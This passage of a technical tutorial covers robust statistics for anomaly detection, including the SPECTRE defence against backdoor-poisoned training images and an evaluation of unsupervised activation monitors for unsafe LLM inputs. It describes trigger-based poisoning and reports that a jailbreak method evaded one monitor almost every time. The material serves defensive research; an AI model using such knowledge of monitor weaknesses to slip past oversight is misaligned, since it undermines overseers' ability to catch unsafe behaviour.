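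Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't solve the problem either. If 10% of the sample has a very high value on a coordinate, its median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations. That error is small, but if it occurs in all 4,096 coordinates, the estimated centre is off by 8.9 standard deviations. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that the error of the coordinatewise median can grow in proportion to ε√d, where ε is the fraction of anomalies and d is the number of features. Tukey's median, which takes medians in all directions at once, avoids this growth but is infeasible to compute exactly when d is large.

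Filtering avoids the growth with a reasonable amount of computation by using a connection between the mean and the variance. If a share ε of the cases moves the mean by s in some direction, those cases must lie about s/ε away on average, so they add at least s²/ε to the variance in that direction. For example, if 10% of the cases move the mean by 1 standard deviation, they lie about 10 standard deviations away and add at least 10 to a variance that should be 1.

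The algorithm therefore computes the covariance matrix and finds the direction with the greatest variance. If that variance is about what a clean sample would have, the algorithm stops and returns the mean. Otherwise, it removes the cases that are most extreme in that direction and starts again. Each round may remove some normal cases, but the procedure is designed to remove more anomalies than normal cases. Anomalies scattered in random directions may remain, but they have little effect on the mean because they largely cancel out.

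If the normal cases follow a Gaussian distribution and the sample is large enough, the error of the final mean is at most proportional to ε√ln(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of anomalies in the data, whatever the number of features. More data can't reduce the error to zero, because several slightly different Gaussian distributions could produce the same contaminated sample.

This version of the filter requires the expected variance, which a designer working with real activations doesn't know. The designer also needs a robust estimate of the covariance matrix. The same approach can produce one by looking for quadratic functions of the features that vary too much, but this takes far more data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) show in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that the number of cases has to grow roughly with d/ε² for the mean and d²/ε² for the covariance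 matrix. With 4,096 features and ε at 10%, this is about 400,000 cases for the mean and 1.7 billion for the covariance matrix, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A straightforward implementation of the theoretical algorithm often removed no outliers, so Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the removal thresholds by experiment. In their tests on synthetic data with up to hundreds of features, the errors of earlier methods grew with the number of features, while the filter's error stayed close to the sampling error of clean data. They also tested the filter on genetic data from Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples distorted the map beyond recognition, and filtering restored it.

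### When single values are wrong

The estimators above treat each case as entirely good or entirely bad, but often only one measurement in a case is wrong. For example, a toxicity classifier might time out and return a default value, or a log might record a tool call twice. Statisticians call this cellwise contamination because it affects individual cells of the data table rather than whole rows.

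If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, a row with d features contains at least one bad cell with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ

If 1% of the cells are bad and each row has 100 features, only 37% of the rows are completely clean. The MCD needs at least half the rows to be clean, so it can fail even though 99% of the cells are correct. Dropping every row with a bad cell would also discard the 99 good values in a typical bad row.

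Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, point out that medians and robust measures of spread still work for each feature, since only 1% of its values are bad. The difficulty is again the relation between features, because a bad value can lie well within its feature's normal range and be wrong only in relation to the others. Nobody can tell which value is wrong when there are only two features, but with more than two correlated features it is often clear, because the good values are consistent with one another.

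DDC (Detect Deviating Cells) predicts each cell from the other features, using robust regressions on one feature at a time, and flags cells that differ a lot from their predictions. *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019) introduces cellHandler, which looks for a small set of cells within a row whose correction would make the whole row look normal. CellHandler is better at finding complex errors, but it needs a robust covariance matrix, more cases than features, and data that form a roughly elliptical cloud. DDC is faster and has none of these requirements.

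*The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2022) describes cellMCD, a method that estimates the covariance matrix and identifies the bad cells at the same time. It chooses a mean, a covariance matrix and a set of flagged cells that make the remaining cells as likely as possible under a normal distribution. A penalty for each flagged cell limits how much good data is discarded. At least 75% of the cells in every column must also stay unflagged, because the covariance of two features can't be estimated if no row has unflagged values for both.

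This cellwise approach can't be affine equivariant. In a data set with four independent, standardised features, the point (10, 0, 0, 0) has one bad cell, but rotating the axes can turn it into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has four. Both points are the same distance from the centre, so the ordinary MCD treats them alike, but a cellwise method can't. Affine equivariant estimators also have a very low breakdown point for bad cells. With d features, changing at most 1/d of the cells in each column (1% for 100 features) is enough to make the ordinary covariance matrix singular, and Raymaekers and Rousseeuw derived a similar limit for all affine equivariant estimators.

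Cellwise methods suit a list of separately measured output features better than raw activations, because individual activation coordinates seldom mean anything. They are also too slow for activations. In Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's timings on 1,000 cases, cellMCD took 1.3 seconds with 20 features and 25 seconds with 50, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary MCD. If the time kept growing at that rate, 4,096 features would take about a year.

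### SPECTRE: finding poisoned training data

Backdoor attacks test these ideas on neural networks. An attacker adds a few training images that contain a trigger, such as a single coloured pixel, and labels them "deer". This trains the network to answer "deer" whenever an image contains the trigger. A defender who examines the activations of all the "deer" images has a contaminated reference sample and no clean one to compare it with.

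*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) presents an early defence. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, removes the images that are most extreme in that direction, and trains a new network on the rest. This works if the poisoned images cause the large variance. But real deer images also vary a lot, and the direction that separates the poisoned ones can have a much smaller variance.

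SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, developed at the University of Washington, first removes the ordinary variation. It works in four steps:

1. Reduce the activations from 4,096 coordinates to at most about 100, keeping the directions with the most variance. This is necessary because there are only about 5,000 images per label, too few for a robust covariance matrix of full size.
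2. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of the clean images with the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
3. Whiten all the images with this estimate. The clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with a larger variance probably owes it to poisoned images.
4. Give each image a quantum-entropy score, remove the highest-scoring images, and train a new network on the rest.

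The quantum-entropy (QUE) score comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. It is a compromise between two simpler scores. The squared length of the whitened vector counts all directions equally, so a weak signal in a few directions gets lost among the rest. The squared projection on the direction of greatest variance detects such a signal but misses anomalies that stand out in other directions. In SPECTRE, the score for a whitened activation x is

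τ = xᵀQx / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

S is the covariance matrix of all the whitened images, ‖S‖ is its largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and exp is the matrix exponential. Q gives each direction a weight that increases exponentially with its excess variance. All directions count equally when α is 0, and only the direction of greatest variance counts when α is very large. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. With that value, if the variance is 3 in one direction, 2 in another and 1 in each of the other 48, the weights are 55, 7.4 and 1, so the first direction has about half of the total weight.

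Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They compared it with the 2018 defence and with a method that splits the activations into two clusters and removes images from the more suspicious one. They told the clustering method which cluster contained more poison, which gave it an unfair advantage. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after retraining.

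| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | 2018 defence | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Three pixels, one per image | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96% | 97% | 93% | 0.1% |

In the third row, each poisoned training image contains one of three pixels, and the attacker later uses all three together. This spreads the poison over several directions, so no single direction shows it clearly.

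The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. With 250 images poisoned by a periodic pattern, the QUE score detected 2 of them without whitening, 105 after whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix, and 248 after whitening with the robust one. With 125 poisoned images and two patterns, it detected 0, 0 and 124. The ordinary matrix does worse because of masking. Whitening with it gives the whole sample, including the poisoned images, a variance of 1 in every direction, so the score has no excess variance to detect.

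SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, and it removes 1.5 times that many, so it always removes some clean images too. Its results also depend heavily on how many directions it keeps in the first step. Keeping 20 in every test removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead chose the number that gave the highest average QUE score in each test, which raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

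The results also depend on the pair of labels. When the attacker disguised 125 dog images as cats using three pixels, SPECTRE removed only one of them, and the backdoor worked 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 53% without a defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined, in which case no scoring rule applied to that layer could have separated them.

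Later work supports the idea behind SPECTRE but not its reliability. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that, in a simplified setting, QUE filtering can fail to reduce the share of poison if the data are not whitened or are whitened with the ordinary covariance matrix. Another version of the same paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, applies SPECTRE to networks that many users train together, and trains a second network only on data from users who pass the filter. But *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies attacks on training sets compressed into a few synthetic images, found that SPECTRE's results were inconsistent across datasets and does not class it as a reliable defence against the paper's strongest attack.

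### Keeping a small trusted sample

A designer who can verify some cases may not need a robust estimator. Anomalies in the rest of the data, even if they are the majority there, can't distort a fit that uses only the verified cases. Johnston and colleagues took this approach, fitting their detector to activations from trusted prompts.

The main drawback of reweighted MCD is lower precision. With ten features and h at 75%, fitting it to 10,000 mostly normal cases gives variances about as precise as 8,800 clean cases would. Verifying 8,800 cases by hand is expensive. A few hundred verified cases are enough for ten features, but not for the thousands of coordinates in an activation. A small sample may also leave out legitimate but uncommon cases, such as conversations in French, and the detector will then flag them.

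Reviewers are less likely to catch joint-only anomalies than obvious errors, because each value looks ordinary on its own. It may be safer to choose reference data by source, for example by using conversations from before a suspect update.

There seems to be little direct evidence on which approach works better. Hayase and colleagues assumed that the defender had no clean data and left out defences that need it, so their results don't show whether SPECTRE would beat a plain Mahalanobis distance fitted to a few hundred trusted images.

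The two approaches also work well together, and even a small trusted sample can make a robust fit safer:

- To choose h, draw 300 cases at random and check them carefully. If none is anomalous, the share of anomalies in the whole sample is below 1% with about 95% confidence, and h can be close to n. If 30 are anomalous, 75% is a sensible choice.
- To check for swamping, score the trusted cases with the robust fit. If it flags many more of them than the intended false-positive rate, the fit has probably excluded a legitimate group.
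- To avoid the problem of random starts, begin the MCD's refitting steps from the trusted cases, provided there are more of them than features.
- If anomalies may be in the majority, use the trusted cases to decide which cluster is normal. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention methods that tolerate much more contamination by returning a list of possible fits instead of one, and a few trusted cases could be enough to choose between them.

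## When there are many features and few examples

An activation often has 4,096 coordinates, so a few hundred trusted cases are far too few. Having that many features causes three separate problems. The fitted covariance matrix becomes inaccurate, random variation in all the other features hides a real anomaly, and the distances between cases become nearly equal. More data solves only the first problem.

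### Errors in the covariance matrix

Suppose 4,096 features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the reference sample has 16,384 cases. The true variance is 1 in every direction. A principal component analysis of the sample nevertheless finds directions whose variances run from 0.25 to 2.25. It searches for the directions with the most and the least variance, so it picks out those in which chance had the largest effect. For p features and n cases, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range as

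(1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))²

The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so a direction with a fitted variance of 0.25 counts four times as much as it should. Other directions count too little, but not by enough to offset this. New normal cases get an average D² of about 5,460 instead of 4,096. This is 15 standard deviations above the mean of the chi-squared distribution, so a cut-off from that distribution would flag practically every normal case.

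The error shows up only in the scores of normal cases kept out of the fit, because the average D² of the reference cases is always almost exactly equal to the number of features. Raising the cut-off corrects the false-positive rate, but some sensitivity is permanently lost. The last column of this table shows how many standard deviations a case has to shift along one direction before a detector with a 5% false-positive rate catches it half the time.

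| Reference cases | Fitted variances | Average D² of new normal cases | Shift caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 4,096 | 12.3 |
| 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4,550 | 12.6 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 5,460 | 13.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 8,200 | 14.7 |
| 4,500 | 0.002 to 3.8 | 46,000 | about 23 |

The last two columns also hold for correlated features, because reversible linear transformations don't affect the Mahalanobis distance. The loss is small with ten cases per feature and severe when there are barely more cases than features. With fewer cases than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse. A sample of 300 cases has no variance in at least 3,797 of the 4,096 directions, so any new case that deviates in one of them would be infinitely far away. In practice, one layerwise monitor for language models, discussed in a later section, relies on only 200 examples.

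### Dilution

The first row of the table shows that even with a perfect covariance matrix, a shift along one direction in 4,096 dimensions has to reach 12.3 standard deviations to be caught half the time. In 20 dimensions, 3.5 is enough, and for a single direction chosen in advance, about 2 is enough. The required shift grows with the number of dimensions because the test pools weak signals over many features, most of which contain no signal.

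A shift of 12 standard deviations can be small in each feature, because the unit is the standard deviation along the direction of the shift. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The shift then moves one feature up by 0.87 and the other down by 0.87, and both values still look ordinary. If the features correlate at 0.5, each would have to move by more than 6 standard deviations, and separate thresholds would easily catch that.

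Among 4,094 unrelated features, the earlier case (1.5, −1.5), which breaks a correlation of 0.9, would set off an alarm only about 12% of the time, compared with 5% for a normal case. If both values in a pair are within 2 standard deviations, the correlation has to be about 0.95 or higher for the anomaly to be caught half the time. Anomalies that break several relations at once are easier to detect, because each broken relation adds to D².

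### Nearly equal distances

The distance between two random cases with 20 independent, standardised features averages 6.2, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 4,096 such features, the average rises to 90.5, but the standard deviation is still about 1. For a typical new case, the nearest of 16,384 reference cases is about 87 away and the farthest about 94, so being the nearest neighbour means very little.

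Nearly equal distances aren't harmful in themselves. If an anomaly shifts every feature by 0.5, its average distance from normal cases rises from 90.5 to 96. That is an increase of only 6%, but it is more than five standard deviations. A shift of 12 along a single direction raises the average by only 0.8. So for a nearest-neighbour detector, the difficulty with nearly equal distances is largely another form of the dilution problem.

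The calculation also assumes that the variance is spread evenly over all the features, which is rarely true of activations. What counts for the spread of distances is the effective number of dimensions,

(λ₁ + … + λ_p)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_p²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If 20 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 4,076 share the rest, the result is about 25, so distances vary almost as much as they would with 25 independent features. Clusters help too. If two clusters in the original example have means 40 apart, cases in the same cluster are about 90.5 apart and cases in different clusters about 99, which is easy to tell apart.

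Whitening helps a nearest-neighbour method detect broken correlations, but it also removes part of this protection. A designer therefore has to choose between sensitivity to broken correlations and distances that vary enough to be useful.

### What the remedies do to a broken correlation

Most remedies alter the covariance matrix or discard part of it, which is a risk when the anomaly shows up only in the correlations. The table applies some of them to the two-feature example, where the correlation is 0.9. (Nobody would need a remedy with two features, but the arithmetic shows what each one costs.)

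| Covariance matrix | D² of (1.5, −1.5), which breaks the relation | D² of (2.5, 2.5), which follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 45 | 6.6 |
| Shrunk 20% towards the identity | 16 | 7.3 |
| Shrunk 50% towards the identity | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Diagonal only | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| First principal component only | 0 | 6.6 |

#### Shrinkage

Linear shrinkage mixes the fitted matrix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I. Liu and Fokoué (2015), in *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection*, give the usual formula:

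Σ(α) = (1 − α)S + α(tr(S)/p)I

Here tr(S)/p is the average variance of the features. The resulting matrix is invertible for any α above 0, even with fewer cases than features. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to estimate, from the data alone, the α that minimises the matrix's expected squared error.

This α is larger when there is less data. Suppose 4,096 features form 2,048 separate pairs, each correlated at 0.9. The best α is then 0.24 with 16,384 cases, 0.55 with 4,096 and 0.83 with 1,000. At 0.83, the score of (1.5, −1.5) on its own pair would fall from 45 to about 5.3, even if S were perfectly accurate. Shrinkage therefore stabilizes the score by moving it toward a sum of squared z-scores.

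Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each fitted variance by its own amount. For example, if every true variance is 1, it can pull fitted variances between 0.25 and 2.25 back to about 1 and leave a variance far outside that range mostly unchanged. Robinson and Latimer (2025) point out in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* that linear shrinkage can perform far below the optimum when there are many strong, correlated nuisance signals, as seems likely in activations. They derived the correction that gives the highest TPR for a single new case, given an assumption about the directions in which anomalies tend to shift. At an FPR of 0.01%, it detected up to 50% more anomalies than the leading alternatives on simulated and real data. The main theory requires more cases than features and excludes data with heavy tails.

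Neither kind of shrinkage changes the directions found in the sample, which are also wrong. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) makes this point for a model in which a few strong directions stand out from noise. The size of the error depends on the direction. Suppose only one pair of the 4,096 features is correlated, at 0.9, and there are 16,384 cases. The fitted direction for h + r is then about 43 degrees off, but the one for h − r, where the broken correlation shows, is only about 12 degrees off. If the correlation is 0.5 or less, neither direction can be distinguished from the random ones, and correcting the variances cannot recover them.

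#### Diagonal matrices

A diagonal covariance matrix keeps only the variances, so a few dozen cases are enough to estimate it roughly. The joint score is then the sum of squared z-scores, which ignores all dependence between the features.

A better version rotates the features first. Linderman and colleagues estimated one average within-class covariance matrix from all the classes together, rotated the features to its principal directions, and then fitted a diagonal matrix to each class. This keeps the average correlations and discards only how the correlations differ between classes. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this method detected unfamiliar images similar to the normal ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 when every class had its own full matrix. The full matrices contain about 295 million separate numbers, and their detection performance stopped improving beyond 128 dimensions.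 On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the full matrices did slightly better than the diagonal ones. Sharing the correlations between clusters therefore seems sensible when there are many clusters with few cases each.

#### Principal components

Keeping only the principal components with the most variance reduces the number of dimensions and makes the remaining variances easier to estimate, but it can be the worst choice for detecting joint-only anomalies. In the two-feature example, the first component, h + r, accounts for 95% of the variance, so a designer who keeps 95% of the variance would drop h − r. The case (1.5, −1.5) would then score 0, the most normal score possible.

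Keeping only the low-variance components isn't a good answer either, because the sample underestimates their variances most. A compromise, as with an autoencoder, is to use both the Mahalanobis distance on the leading components and the squared error on the rest. But the squared error weights all the low-variance directions equally, so breaking a very tight relation between features raises the score much less than it would if each direction were scaled by its variance.

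#### Regularised robust covariance

If the reference sample may also contain anomalies, shrinkage alone isn't enough. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) can cope with the anomalies, but it needs more cases than features. Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, removed this limit by combining the two methods. They standardise each feature with robust estimates of its centre and spread, then look for the subset H that gives the smallest determinant of

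K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)c S(H)

S(H) is the covariance matrix of the subset, c is the MCD's consistency factor, and T is a target matrix, usually the identity. The MCD's refitting steps still work, and the algorithm starts them from six robust estimates instead of many random ones.

The recommended weight ρ is the smallest one that keeps the largest variance in any direction at no more than 50 times the smallest, so a matrix already within that limit gets no shrinkage. This rule also prevents any fitted variance from collapsing to zero, however bad the contamination. However, the method loses affine equivariance, so linearly mixing the features can change which cases it flags.

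When one direction dominates the activations, the limit of 50 can erase nearly every other correlation. Suppose the 4,096 standardised features share a tendency that accounts for 12% of the total variance, so that the variance in that direction is 500. Keeping the ratio at 50 then requires a ρ of about 0.91. The h − r direction, with a true variance of 0.1, gets a fitted variance of 0.92, and the score of (1.5, −1.5) falls from 45 to 4.9. Boudt and colleagues also allow targets that include correlations, such as a matrix of rank correlations. If the target already contains the dominant direction, ρ can be much smaller.

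#### Random subspaces

Liu and Fokoué avoid large matrices by working with small random sets of features. In each round, their algorithm draws a random sample of the cases, with replacement, and a random set of features. They suggest using either the square root of the total number of features or a fifth of the number of cases, whichever is smaller. The algorithm computes the determinant of each round's covariance matrix and keeps the rounds with the smallest determinants. If there are more features than cases, it then selects the features that occur most often in those rounds and computes the final distance using only those features.

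A round can detect a relation between two features only if it draws both. With 64 features drawn from 4,096, this happens about once in 4,160 rounds, so 1,000 rounds have only a 21% chance of including a given pair. The argument for robustness is also unconvincing. It relies on each random sample having a 37% chance of leaving out any given anomaly, but if there are ten anomalies, a sample leaves out all of them only about once in 22,000 draws.

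Liu and Fokoué objected to regularised methods mainly because inverting large matrices took too long, even with a few hundred features. This is no longer a good reason to avoid them, since inverting a matrix with 4,096 rows is routine on current hardware.

#### Choosing between them

The plain covariance matrix is probably good enough with ten or more reference cases per feature, provided the cut-off comes from held-out cases. With one to ten, nonlinear shrinkage is worth trying. With less than one, it may be better to cut the number of features by hand, or to divide them into small related groups and fit a covariance matrix to each. Grouping loses the relations between groups, but the designer decides which relations to keep.

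### Local sparsity in language models

Another approach is to look for a representation in which few features matter in each case. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried this on six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Local sparsity is the idea that similar inputs share most of their few active SAE latents. A detector could then compare a new input with similar safe ones on those few latents and ignore the thousands of others.

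For each model, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples, used 80% to fit the detectors and held out the rest. The safe examples came from mathematics, programming and general instruction datasets, plus harmless cases from two safety benchmarks and correct refusals of attacks from a third. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples came from the same three benchmarks, which were BeaverTails (harmful requests), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks generated by eight methods). The detectors used the activation at the last token of the model's response, taken from one middle or later layer and then encoded by an SAE with 16,384 latents.

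The simpler of the two main methods, FreqMask-KM, has four steps:

1. Divide the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which assigns each case to the nearest cluster mean.
2. Find the latents that are active most often across all the safe examples, and keep the top 25 to 400, depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
3. Assign a new case to the cluster with the nearest mean.
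4. Add up the absolute differences between the case and that mean over the latents in the mask.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_cj|, summed over the latents j in the mask

where z_j is the value of latent j and μ_cj is its mean in the chosen cluster c. The mask is the same for every cluster, so the method is local only in that it compares each case with the nearest cluster.

The second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, trains a separate mask for each cluster so that a few latents can reconstruct the cluster's activations. On four of the six models, it also trains a small adjustment to the SAE for each sufficiently large cluster. The score is the reconstruction error, as with an autoencoder.

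The main baselines were the Mahalanobis distance on the original activations and a mixture of Gaussians with diagonal covariances. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples shows how well a supervised method can do. Each table entry gives the AUROC and the TPR at 5% FPR, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
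|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 / 46% | 0.881 / 66% | 0.914 / 68% | 0.896 / 69% | 0.993 / 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 / 41% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.937 / 46% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.972 / 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 / 46% | 0.942 / 64% | 0.915 / 43% | 0.917 / 58% | 0.993 / 96% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.843 / 42% | 0.925 / 73% | 0.900 / 54% | 0.919 / 72% | 0.990 / 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 / 64% | 0.861 / 62% | 0.856 / 26% | 0.904 / 64% | 0.983 / 94% |
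| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 / 26% | 0.780 / 34% | 0.762 / 29% | 0.794 / 36% | 0.982 / 88% |
| Average without Qwen2 1.5B | 0.893 / 48% | 0.903 / 61% | 0.904 / 47% | 0.909 / 62% | 0.986 / 94% |

Unsupervised detection clearly works to some extent on the five larger models. But the ordinary Mahalanobis distance comes within 0.016 of the best average AUROC, and at an FPR of 5% it detects as many unsafe cases as FreqMask-KM. The mixture of Gaussians is about as good as LearnedMask-LoRA on both measures.

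### Is local sparsity the reason?

Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. As evidence, they measured how many principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance in the safe examples.

| Model | All 16,384 latents | Latents in the shared mask | Each cluster's own most active latents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
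| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

The medians for Qwen2 1.5B and Ministral were 36 and 40.5. The numbers in the first column are also small, so the safe examples already have a low effective dimension before any clustering or masking, and the table doesn't show that the sparsity has to be local. The measure also ignores the last 10% of the variance, where a broken correlation would be most likely to show.

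The most direct test of whether local sparsity explains the success is to give each cluster its own mask of the latents most often active in it. If local sparsity were the reason, separate masks should work at least as well as one shared mask. Instead, they lowered the average AUROC on the larger models from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA uses separate masks successfully, but it also uses a different scoring rule, so its result can't be attributed to the masks alone.

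Removing the mask made little difference on four of the six models. The mask raised AUROC by 0.119 on gpt-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, but by at most 0.010 on Ministral, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and it slightly lowered AUROC on Qwen2. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe cases had nearly the same active latents in the mask, with a median overlap of at least 94%. The unsafe cases differed mainly in how strongly those latents were active.

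The study also isn't a good test of what happens with few examples. It had about 165,000 cases for fitting and at most 4,096 coordinates, so there were at least 40 cases per feature. With that many, variances that should be 1 are estimated at between about 0.71 and 1.34, and the covariance matrix is fairly accurate, so the single Mahalanobis detector did best with the least regularisation tried. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate covariance matrix to each cluster, with far fewer cases, strong regularisation usually worked best. Even with strong regularisation, the per-cluster detector did worse than adding up the absolute differences on three of the five larger models.

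Small differences between the methods mean little, because Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each model by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples. The settings strongly affect the scores. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, at 100 clusters, a mask of 50 latents scored 0.378, worse than chance, and a mask of 200 scored 0.915. A designer without unsafe examples could not reliably find the good settings. The baselines had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but all the results are probably better than an unsupervised detector would achieve in practice.

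### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove that FreqMask-KM can learn the pattern of safe data without an enormous sample. The theorem compares the fitted detector with an ideal version that has unlimited safe data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

η + L[ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ)))]

Here n is the number of safe examples, K is the number of clusters, and π is the share of examples in the smallest cluster. The most important quantity is s, the largest number of latents in the mask that vary within any one cluster. The typical and greatest distances from a cluster's mean, measured within the mask, are v and B. L measures how closely safe scores crowd around the threshold, while ρ and η are errors from the clustering. The total number of latents, d, doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only for identifying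 the right mask, which requires

n ≥ 8 ln(4d/δ)/γ²

where γ is the gap in frequency between the last latent in the mask and the first one left out.

This supports the intuition that adding rarely active latents needn't require much more data. But the theorem doesn't show that the clustering errors are small, and they may well grow with the number of latents. The theorem also requires an SAE trained on separate data, whereas the experiments used the same pool of safe examples for both.

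The condition on γ is demanding too. With 165,000 examples, 16,384 latents and a δ of 5%, the gap has to be at least 2.6 percentage points. A mask of 400 latents has an average gap of at most 0.25 points between neighbouring frequencies, so the condition probably fails for Llama 3 and Qwen3. (This may not matter much in practice, since exchanging two latents with similar frequencies would seldom change the score a lot.)

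Most importantly, the theorem concerns only safe data, so the ideal detector could still be useless at recognising unsafe inputs. A separate result uses an artificial example to show that masking can help in principle. In the example, one feature separates safe from unsafe inputs perfectly, and all the others are weak, seldom active noise. As the number of noise features grows, the AUROC of the unmasked distance falls towards 0.5, while the AUROC of the masked distance stays at 1. The decline is slow, and the formulas still give an unmasked AUROC of about 0.65 with 16,384 noise features. Masking works here because the useful feature is also the most frequently active one, which isn't guaranteed for a real anomaly.

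### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

The results so far come from safe test cases that resemble the safe training data. Chen and colleagues then added two new safe datasets to the test: HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and a set of ordinary helpful conversations. With these added, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM over all the unsafe cases combined was between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so on those models the detector tended to rank safe cases as more suspicious than unsafe ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar safe cases, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

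A small labelled sample corrected most of this. Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, and added half of the familiar safe cases. They used these to fit a separate rescaling of the score in each cluster,

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

while pulling a_c and b_c towards common values in clusters with few labels. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986 for FreqMask-KM and between 0.976 and 0.990 for LearnedMask-LoRA. At the same 5% threshold, the two methods now flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless cases. Even about ten labels of each kind brought FreqMask-KM up to between 0.730 and 0.892.

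The recovery is useful, but it no longer shows that the detector can find harms nobody anticipated. One per cent of the unsafe data is about 3,100 labelled examples, which come from the same benchmarks as the test cases. Half of the unsafe cases fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless cases fell into one to three others. The rescaling can therefore achieve a lot just by learning which clusters are dangerous. A new kind of attack, or a third unfamiliar but harmless subject, might fall into a cluster where the labels give the wrong correction.

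Chen and colleagues also tested FreqMask-KM, at its normal threshold, against an existing method for making models comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with Llama 3 and 47 of 50 with Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fixed defences being generally weak against attackers who adapt. But the attack adapted only to the model's refusals, not to the anomaly score, so this was also a fair test of detecting an attack that was new to the detector.

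## Setting the alarm threshold and tracing an alarm to its features

An anomaly score needs a threshold to produce alarms. Setting it too low wastes reviewers' time on harmless cases, and setting it too high hides anomalies from them. If the features are normally distributed, the threshold can be calculated from theory, but it is safer to base it on the scores of held-out normal cases. Reviewers also need to know which features caused each alarm. This is immediately clear when each feature has its own threshold, but a joint score must first be broken down by feature.

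### The chi-squared cut-off and its F correction

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) describes the 97.5% chi-squared cut-off for D² as common practice. The cut-off is exact only if the features are jointly normal and the designer knows their means and covariance matrix. With an estimated matrix, it flags too many new cases. Hubert and colleagues give the same warning about robust distances.

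If the features really are normal, there is an exact correction for the ordinary mean and covariance matrix. With p features and n reference cases, the D² of a new normal case is distributed as

p(n² − 1) / (n(n − p)) × F(p, n − p)

where F(p, n − p) is the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. With ten features and 50 reference cases, the 97.5% cut-off rises from 20.5 to 29.8. A designer who kept the chi-squared value would flag 13% of new normal cases instead of 2.5%. For robust distances the F distribution is only an approximation, but Hubert and colleagues consider it better than the chi-squared distribution in small samples.

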